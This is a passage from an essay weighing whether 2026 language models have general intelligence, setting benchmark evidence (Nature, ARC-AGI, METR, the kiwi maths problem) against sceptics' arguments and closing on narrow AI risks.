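The direction of the change is more informative than the numbers. When p is 0 or less, a single zero makes M(p) zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's score depends partly on how small that number is. The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of full marks, the ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but by the same formula Fourati's score would more than double, to about 55. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, which avoids having to choose an average.

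### Do current models already have general intelligence?

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that the answer is yes. An earlier essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, had made the same claim. It compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was primitive by later standards but could already be programmed for general purposes.

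Writing for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the argument Chen and colleagues make in *Nature*. They look for breadth (abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no person has all of these.

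Chen and colleagues then consider three tiers of evidence. The first covers roughly what a Turing test requires, including basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The second tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough.

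Their argument rests on performance at many unusually demanding tasks, so it avoids the faulty inference from a single task. They themselves use the pocket calculator as an example of something superhuman that lacks general intelligence.

Part of the argument still depends on the hidden premise. Chen and colleagues complain that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". That is true, but a short conversation with a stranger is good evidence of general ability only because we already know a great deal about how people acquire skills. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine. Maudlin goes further and argues that behaviour alone can never be enough, since an enormous table of prepared answers could imitate any conversation. This shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it is a weak reason to doubt any particular model,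 because nobody could build such a table.

Chen and colleagues also start from a demanding definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that they later call requiring control of a body anthropocentric bias, although their own definition refers to human abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if these were the same, and questions whether theirs is a good question to ask.

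Mitchell, by contrast, argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, and that models fail in ways that people don't. One of her examples is a maths problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

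She also argues that tests designed for people rely on assumptions that don't hold for models, for example that no test-taker has memorised a large part of the internet. This is the hidden premise again. She is right that a high bar exam score means less for a model than for a law student.

Some of her claims are too strong. She says that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, but researchers have used scores on simple benchmarks to predict performance on much harder agent tasks. Models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. The kiwi example shows a real fault in the models tested, but current models are far better at mathematics, and probably few of them would still subtract the small kiwis.

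Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that success on benchmarks, even many of them, is not enough to show general intelligence, because systems can produce the same behaviour by different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, including photographs they haven't seen before, but this doesn't mean that they can reason abstractly. In one comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but only the people became less confident when there was little evidence.

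The difference in the news example matters in practice because someone who relies on a rating needs to know when it is uncertain. But a difference in process matters for generality only if it affects what the system can do. It would be odd to call a model narrow if it could do everything a person can, including identifying when its answers are uncertain, but used very different methods.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down early AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote that the proofs mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

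Human mathematicians also achieve a lot by recombining known techniques, so recombination is a weak reason to dismiss the proofs. Mitchell herself notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls refuting an Erdős conjecture "a piece of cake" for models like GPT-5.6. The answer to an open problem can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found it.

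METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also found that models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can work on, have grown quickly. This weakens one of the objections raised by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. However, finishing one long task is different from learning a client's preferences over several months.

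The definitions give this evidence different weight. For Chen and colleagues, olympiad medals help show that models have reached the second tier, which is enough under their definition. Even a proof of a famous open problem would not raise GPT-5's score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the model already had full marks for mathematics. Chollet gives more weight to solving new problems than to repeating known solutions, but he would give a proof less weight the more mathematical training the model had received.

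Models have had mixed results on Chollet's own kind of test. Fourati notes that GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set. GPT-5.5 later solved 85%. Alberto called GPT-5.6's score on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, "scandalously bad and scandalously good". Later models may do better. Each new version tests whether models can handle a new kind of problem, so early failures are informative even if later ones succeed.

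The new evidence is also biased towards the areas in which developers can train models most effectively: proofs, which a computer can check, and software, which makes up most of METR's tasks. It is weak evidence of how well a model would run a school or calm a frightened patient. Still, mathematics, software, translation and conversation together cover far more than any chess program did. Inferring general ability from one narrow skill is as invalid as it was in 1997, but Deep Blue's example does not show that the models of 2026 are narrow.

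### Does failing an easy task show that a model is narrow?

Sceptics often use the same inference in reverse:

1. A model fails at a task that almost every person can do.
2. A person who failed at it would lack general ability.
3. So the model lacks general ability.

Inferring from miscounted kiwis that a model lacks general intelligence relies on the same unstated assumption as inferring from good translations that it has general intelligence, and fails for the same reason. Someone who rejects the inference from translations can't consistently accept the one from kiwis.

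Even a tiny language model beat every human player at guessing the next token of a web page, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Johnson mentions another of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and humans can't.

A failure may also have a narrower cause than it seems. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote puzzles about balanced scales, in which the test-taker works out which shapes weigh the same. Both versions of the puzzles used the same kind of equations, but one described the scales in words and the other showed them in pictures. Successive models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Someone who saw only the picture results might have concluded that the models couldn't do the algebra, when their main difficulty was with the images.

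Overall, newer models did much better on the tests in that study. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into about 98%. But models remained poor at noticing what was missing from a picture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a basic limit of the models' design, which more data might not overcome, though they acknowledge that too little visual training data could also explain it.

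One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model can do everything people can. Burnell and colleagues apply this standard to their ten faculties, which range from perception to social cognition. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. They add that researchers still need to find out what such a weakness would mean in practice.

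Taken literally, this standard would exclude most people. Suppose scores on the ten faculties follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, about the figure for different mental tests in people. The chance that a person is above the median on all k faculties is then:

P(above the median on all k) = 1 / (k + 1)

With ten faculties, one person in 11 has none that is below average. Most of the others still hold down jobs and run households well. A model that scored slightly below the median for attention would be in the same position. One that scored below almost everyone, as the early models did on perceptual reasoning, would have a much more serious gap.

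The size and number of a model's failures therefore matter more than whether it has any. It also matters whether a failure persists with a better prompt or a different presentation of the task, and whether it affects many other tasks. Miscounting letters affects few other tasks, whereas a model that can't store new memories will struggle with anything that depends on experience of a particular workplace.

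Human intelligence may not be fully general either. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and lift well, so tests of fitness would produce a general factor, but even the fittest person can't survive unaided on Venus. Pinker goes further and considers "general intelligence" meaningless, except as a name for the statistical factor in test scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the unevenness of models' abilities is a basic property or only an effect of comparing them with people. If it is mostly an effect of the comparison, people's abilities would look just as uneven when measured against a model's. The unevenness would still matter to employers, who need human tasks done.

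### Narrow skills can still be dangerous

A system doesn't need general intelligence to do serious harm. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither would need to remember earlier conversations or understand a film. A model that scores low on their AGI scale could be more dangerous than one that scores high, if its few strengths included one of these abilities.

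Even ordinary language skills can be misused. Suppose a swindler speaks only English and has a model that translates flawlessly into 50 languages but is mediocre at everything else. He can write to people in all 50 without bad grammar giving him away. Testing whether the model counts as an AGI would not reveal this risk, but a simple test of its translations would.

Narrow superiority can also cause accidents when people assume that a system will be as reliable at the next task as it was at the last. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because small changes in wording or format can make it fail unpredictably. Hospital staff who have checked a model's translations of 200 discharge letters may start to trust its advice on doses too. They would know that a human translator isn't a pharmacist, and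 the translator would probably tell them so.
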